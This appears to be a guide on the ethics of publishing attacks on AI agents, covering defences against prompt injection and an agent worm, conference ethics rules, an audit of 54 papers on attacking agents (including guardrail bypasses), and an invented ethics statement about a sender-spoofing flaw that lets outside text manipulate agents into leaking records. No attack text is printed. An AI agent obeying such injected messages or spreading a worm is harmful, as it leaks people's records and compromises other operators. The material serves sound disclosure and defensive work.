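| What stays exposed | Attacks that spread without changing files, and flaws in the sandbox itself | Misleading answers, and any tool the software doesn't control | Requests that look genuine, and tired reviewers |
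| How researchers attacked it | One worm on four models, not adapted to the sandbox | The team's own attacks on one framework, without counts | Simulated attackers and reviewers |

No serious attacker has tried to defeat any of the three defences. A paper can still recommend them if it says so. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, reaches a similarly balanced conclusion that limits on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but make the agent less flexible, while marking untrusted text only partly reduces the risk.

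The recommendation can be short. For the payment agents, it might read: "Companies using this product should set the payment system to reject any account that is not on the supplier list, and have an employee confirm additions to the list by phone. This takes a few minutes per new supplier. It does not stop false invoices from existing suppliers. We tried 50 emails written to get around the list, and none led to a payment to a new account." An operator can act on this without understanding prompt injection, and another researcher can see what to test next.

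### Whether a defence justifies publishing the attack

As in the break-even model, only operators who adopt a defence benefit from it. A defence that requires a redesigned framework protects almost nobody in the first months after publication, so it is a weak reason to consider an attack safe to publish, though authors sometimes present defences this way.

AgentWorm is a better case for publication because the sandbox already existed, and the results for each stage show operators why restricting commands isn't enough. But operators don't need the worm's exact wording to change a setting, so the defence doesn't justify publishing that wording.

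Recommending an unreliable defence can make publication more harmful. An operator who reads that restricting commands reduced attack success to zero may feel safe enough to connect the agent to more accounts and busier channels. If the agent already carries the worm, it will then spread it to more agents than it otherwise would have.

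## Writing and reviewing the ethics statement

In the ethics statement, the authors justify their decisions about reporting, detail and defences to readers who weren't involved in making them. The statement rarely fills more than a page, but at a leading security conference a poor one can get a paper rejected before anyone reviews the rest.

### What six security conferences required in 2026

Conferences set their rules each year in a call for papers. USENIX, an association that runs one of the largest security conferences, had the most detailed rules for 2026. Every paper needed an "Ethical Considerations" appendix naming everyone the work might affect, including companies, the public and the research team. Authors had to explain how the experiments and the publication might harm each party, what they had done about it, and which harms remained. They also had to give separate reasons for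 doing the research and for publishing it.

USENIX counted violations of rights as harms, even when nobody lost anything. A test that makes an agent reveal a stranger's medical schedule violates that person's privacy, even if the researcher deletes the message at once.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compares the rules of six security conferences. The table's entries for NDSS, EuroS&P and AsiaCCS come from that comparison, and the entries for the other three come from the conferences' own calls for papers.

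| Conference | Separate ethics section | Harms and benefits | Reporting flaws to those who can fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required for every affected party | As soon as the authors find them, unless they argue convincingly for a delay |
| IEEE S&P | Required, but may say "None" | Expected in some cases | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
| CCS | Required if the paper raises concerns, as an analysis of real-world flaws does | Required in the same cases | Follows USENIX's policy |
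| NDSS | Expected in some cases | Required | Expected in some cases |
| EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule |
| AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX could reject one without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), reviewers flag doubtful papers for a research ethics committee, which can recommend rejection. Happe and Cito point out that EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics, so authors have to guess what reviewers expect.

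USENIX's guidelines treat the chance that attackers will find a flaw independently as a reason to tell the responsible company quickly.

The same conferences also push authors to release their material. USENIX required authors to share code and data when they submitted a paper, or to explain why they couldn't. Its call for artefacts warned that the conference would reject accepted papers that withheld material without a satisfactory reason, though it listed exploits for unpatched flaws as a possible exception. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* suggests sharing redacted or synthetic versions instead. A researcher who withholds a payload therefore has to explain why in two appendices, and the explanations should match.

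USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix for its 2027 conference but no longer requires it. It expects established kinds of research to need little analysis and wants authors to concentrate on new or substantial risks. An attack on a deployed network of agents will usually pose such risks, so a paper describing one should still include the appendix.

Machine-learning conferences have tended to ask broader questions. NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the next year. In its 2025 checklist, it asked whether a paper discussed possible harms and whether the authors had safeguards for releasing high-risk models or data. ICML required an impact statement that year but offered a stock sentence for papers with nothing particular to report, and ICLR made its ethics statement optional. None of the three conferences asked on these forms when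 the authors had told a vendor about a flaw, so authors who submit an attack paper to such a conference should add that date.

### The Menlo Report's four principles

Most of these rules draw on the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. According to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), it grew out of a dispute over whether researchers may infiltrate botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The report sets out four principles:

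- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't. The owner of an agent that receives a test message hasn't agreed to anything, even if no human ever reads the message.
- Beneficence means reducing likely harms and weighing what remains against the benefits.
- Justice means sharing the risks and benefits fairly. A warning that helps large companies change their settings may expose small ones that have nobody to do it.
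- Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law, being open about methods and answering for the results.

These principles can conflict. For example, the earlier break-even model covers only beneficence. It may support publication because total harm falls, even if operators who can't protect themselves end up worse off. Justice is then a reason to wait, or to help those operators first. USENIX asked authors in this position to state which principle they had followed and why.

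Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, and those who discussed the report did not find it very "actionable". In the 99 calls for papers they studied, no conference cited the report until 2022, ten years after it came out.

### An audit of 54 papers on attacking agents

Happe and Cito examined how researchers report on ethics when they build AI agents for hacking. They searched a database of published research in June 2026 and kept 35 of 215 results. To catch preprints, they also checked 186 papers citing two early works in the field and kept 19. All 54 papers present an agent that carries out attacks and report tests of it. Happe and Cito left out benchmarks, advisory chatbots and programs that only write exploits.

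They scored each paper on eleven dimensions:

1. An ethics section or statement
2. The parties involved and how they benefit
3. Harms weighed against benefits
4. The risk of misuse
5. The effect of future, more capable models
6. Protection of the laboratory and the test targets
7. Review by an ethics board
8. Reports of new flaws to vendors
9. Reports of bypassed guardrails to model providers
10. Conditions on releasing code and prompts
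11. Advice to defenders

Happe scored all the papers, and the pair discussed difficult cases. Two language models then scored them separately, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

| What the paper reports | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the laboratory or test targets | 49 | 91% |
| A risk of misuse | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the code | 21 | 39% |
| Any advice to defenders | 17 | 31% |
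| Bypassing a model's guardrails | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and a decision | 4 | 7% |
| Telling the provider about a guardrail bypass | 0 | 0% |

The main finding is the gap between the 57% that recognise a risk of misuse and the 15% that do something concrete about it, though its size depends on what counts as concrete. Happe and Cito count reporting a flaw or bypass to those who can fix it, restricting access to the code for safety reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. They don't count general advice, such as hardening a system. This standard is strict, since most of these agents use well-known attacks that ordinary hardening would help against. Counting general advice raises the 15% to 33%.

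The most generous reading also counts every paper that doesn't mention releasing its code, and treats laboratory safeguards as a sign that the authors recognised the risk. On that reading, 96% of papers recognise the risk and 70% act on it, which is a much smaller gap.

Happe and Cito acknowledge that the audit covers only what papers say, so a team that warned a provider without mentioning it would count as having done nothing. It is still striking that no paper mentions reporting a guardrail bypass to the provider, since a bypass is a flaw in the provider's product that the provider may be able to fix. Three teams did contact providers, but about dangerous abilities they had seen. Researchers who get around a model's refusals while testing a multi-agent system may therefore have two flaws to report, one in the system and one in the model.

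The percentages can't be applied to papers about flaws in multi-agent products. Happe and Cito studied agents built to attack, and only one of the 54 papers found a new vulnerability, so there was usually no vendor to tell. Papers on multi-agent flaws may do better on some points. Five of the seven attack papers compared earlier clearly withhold something, whereas only four of these 54 mention withholding code or limiting access for safety reasons. Seven hand-picked papers are not a reliable sample, but someone could apply the same eleven dimensions to a proper one.

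### Sentences that leave the main question open

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors may neglect ethics because they don't realise what consequences their work could have. The stock sentences below make those consequences easy to overlook. Each can be true and still leave a reviewer unable to judge the decision to publish.

| Sentence | What it leaves open | What a reviewer can ask |
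|---|---|---|
| "The aim of this work is defensive." | What other people will do with it | Which defenders can do something new after reading the paper, and how soon? |
| "We ran all tests in an isolated environment." | What happens after publication | What could a reader use against someone else's system? |
| "Attackers already know these techniques." | Which attackers, and which parts of the attack | How long did a skilled person need to rebuild the attack from the published description? |
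| "We followed responsible disclosure." | Who received a report, when, and what they did | What are the dates and replies, and who is still exposed? |
| "Our ethics board approved the study." | Whether the board understood the security risks | What did the board see, and did it consider publication? |

The first sentence describes the authors' intentions, but people with other intentions can read the paper too. In Happe and Cito's audit, 72% of papers presented their agent as a way to relieve the shortage of security testers or make testing available to more people. Only 15% said it would prepare defenders. A tool that lets people without expertise test a system also lets them attack one, and the statement should discuss that risk.

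Isolation is very important while an experiment is running, especially with a worm, but it no longer protects people once somebody else downloads the code. Most of the audited papers describe laboratory precautions, so a reviewer will often find a careful paragraph on isolation and nothing about protecting anyone outside the laboratory.

An ethics board is useful when people take part in a study or their data appear in it. But USENIX warns that these boards aren't expected to understand security research well, and that their approval doesn't replace the authors' own analysis. It also rejects the excuse that earlier papers did the same thing, because technology and knowledge change.

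### A model statement with a reviewer's comments

Suppose a hosted platform lets agents from different companies message one another. When an agent forwards a message, the platform replaces the original sender's name with that agent's, so an outsider's text can appear to come from a trusted partner. The platform, the ethics statement below and its figures are invented. A reviewer's comments follow each part of the statement.

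> The flaw puts at risk the platform's operator, the about 3,000 companies whose agents use the platform, and the people whose records those agents can read. Attackers could use the flaw to obtain those records. Other messaging services may have the same flaw, which would put their customers at risk too.

This statement covers people who have never heard of the platform. It also mentions attackers, whom only 31% of the audited papers included among the parties. The authors should specify what kind of records they mean, since leaked delivery dates are less serious than leaked medical files. They have also left themselves out, but a clause on any legal or other risk to the team would be enough to fix this.

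> The operator gave us written permission before we began. We used only our own accounts, filled them with invented records, and blocked messages to all other accounts.

Permission and invented data settle most questions about the experiment, but the authors need to explain how they blocked the messages. A filter outside the agents would be much more convincing than instructing the agents not to send any. The authors should also confirm that they checked the logs and that no test message got out.

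> We reported the flaw to the operator on 2 March and included the messages we had used. The operator confirmed the flaw on 9 March, began showing the original sender on 20 April, and told its customers on 4 May. On 11 March we also wrote to four other services with the same flaw. Two have fixed it, one says the behaviour is intended, and one has not replied.

The statement includes the dates and replies a reviewer needs, except the date of discovery. The team acted quickly if it found the flaw in February, but if it found the flaw the previous October, it should explain why it left users exposed for five months. The team should also state when it told the last two services that it would publish.

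> Publication may help attackers target the two services that have not fixed the flaw. The general weakness is already public, but a colleague who had only our summary needed nine working days to build a successful attack. We therefore describe the flaw but withhold the attack messages. Reviewers can run them on our server.

The colleague's nine days support the decision to withhold the messages, but the authors could repeat the test with a capable AI model. They should also give a date for reconsidering whether to release the messages. The reviewer should check that the withheld messages don't appear in the appendix or the code.

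> The repair does not help if an attacker controls a real partner's agent. On the repaired platform, 11 of 200 messages sent this way still obtained a record. Customers of all five services can prevent this by denying private records to any agent that reads outside messages, but those agents then cannot answer questions about orders. We are publishing because most of these customers would not otherwise hear about the risk.

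Few statements report the remaining harm with a number, a defence and the cost of that defence. But 11 in 200 sounds safer than it is. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who sends 20 messages has a 68% chance of obtaining at least one record (1 − 0.945²⁰). The authors explain why they are publishing but not why they did the research. They also don't discuss future models, which Happe and Cito recommend adding to every statement of this kind. Two more sentences would cover both:

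> We began the study because companies were already sending orders through these agents, and we knew of no test of how the platform labels forwarded messages. Better models may let people without expertise rebuild the attack, so we expect withholding our messages to help for a few months at most.

At a conference with anonymous review, the submitted version may need small changes to keep its authors anonymous. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy asks authors to leave out full CVE numbers because these can reveal who found a flaw. Exact dates can do the same if the operator has publicly thanked the finders. The sentence "the operator fixed the flaw 49 days after our report" gives reviewers the same information without the dates.

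### Whether the rules change what researchers do

Rules affect what authors write. Hantke and colleagues report that when USENIX made ethics sections compulsory for its 2025 conference, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because they lacked the section. Authors presumably learned to include one, but that doesn't show that anyone ran an experiment differently.

Several interviewees feared that too much regulation would lead to mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the ethics section. The interviewees weren't a representative sample. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, which if anything makes their doubts about ethics rules more interesting.

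Happe and Cito are also sceptical. A team that tests known attacks in its own laboratory usually has no new flaw to report and no need for an ethics board. It can satisfy most of the rules by describing who might be harmed. Their audit can't show whether this happens, because most of the papers were written before the 2026 rules.

Rules that require an action by a certain date seem more likely to change behaviour than rules that require a discussion of possible harms, which researchers can write the night before submission. S&P requires researchers to report flaws before the deadline for replying to reviewers. A doctoral student who would have waited until the paper was accepted therefore has to write to the vendor earlier, and reviewers can ask what the vendor replied.

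Writing the statement can change a project if the authors start early enough. A team that lists everyone its test messages could reach may notice that it needs a better filter. USENIX advises researchers to begin thinking about ethics as early as possible. It also considers researchers unethical if they foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then explain in the paper how others might avoid it.

USENIX's changes to its ethics requirements make it possible to measure their effect. For 2025 it required authors to consider ethics but didn't make them follow its guidelines precisely. For 2026 it expected the full analysis, and for 2027 it made the appendix optional. Someone could count the reports to vendors, restricted releases and pieces of useful advice in attack papers from each year. If these became rarer in 2027, the rule had probably been changing conduct. Otherwise the result would be harder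 to interpret, because authors may have kept good habits they learned under the rule.

### When the preprint appears before the review

Many authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before any reviewer has seen it. USENIX and S&P both allow this during review. For the second 2026 cycle of USENIX Security, authors submitted their papers on 5 February and received decisions on 14 May. A reviewer's objection to a payload in the paper could therefore have come up to 14 weeks after the preprint made it public, and rejecting the paper wouldn't have removed the payload from the internet.

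S&P's dates leave a similar gap, because an author could post the preprint on the day of submission and tell the vendor just before the deadline for replying to reviewers, without missing either date. That would go against the conference's general expectation that researchers avoid "gratuitous harm" to users, but the ethics committee could object only afterwards. Authors can ask USENIX to hold the official version of an accepted paper until the conference opens, but this doesn't help if a preprint is already public.

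Happe and Cito's audit gives no sign that peer review had fixed weak ethics statements. Preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as peer-reviewed papers, and all the papers that restricted access to their code for safety reasons were preprints. But 68% of the preprints released code or attack prompts, compared with 40% of the peer-reviewed papers. With 19 preprints and 35 peer-reviewed papers, none of these differences was statistically significant.

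Authors should treat the upload of a paper as its publication. By then the statement should be finished, vendors should have had their time to respond, and someone outside the team should have checked the whole package for ways to misuse it. Some researchers want outside review even earlier. Hantke and colleagues describe proposals for registering studies in advance and for sharing review boards between institutions. These boards could advise a team before it runs an experiment. Such advice would be especially useful for tests on live agent networks, where the worst mistakes may happen before anyone writes a paper.

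A reviewer who finds a working payload in a public preprint shouldn't wait until the review to object. The reviewer can ask the conference's chairs to contact the authors that day and find out whether the vendor knows about the flaw. If the authors then replace the preprint, the old version may remain available, but fewer people will come across it. The reviewer shouldn't send the submission to the vendor, because it is confidential, but the chairs can point the vendor to the public preprint without revealing that the paper is under review.
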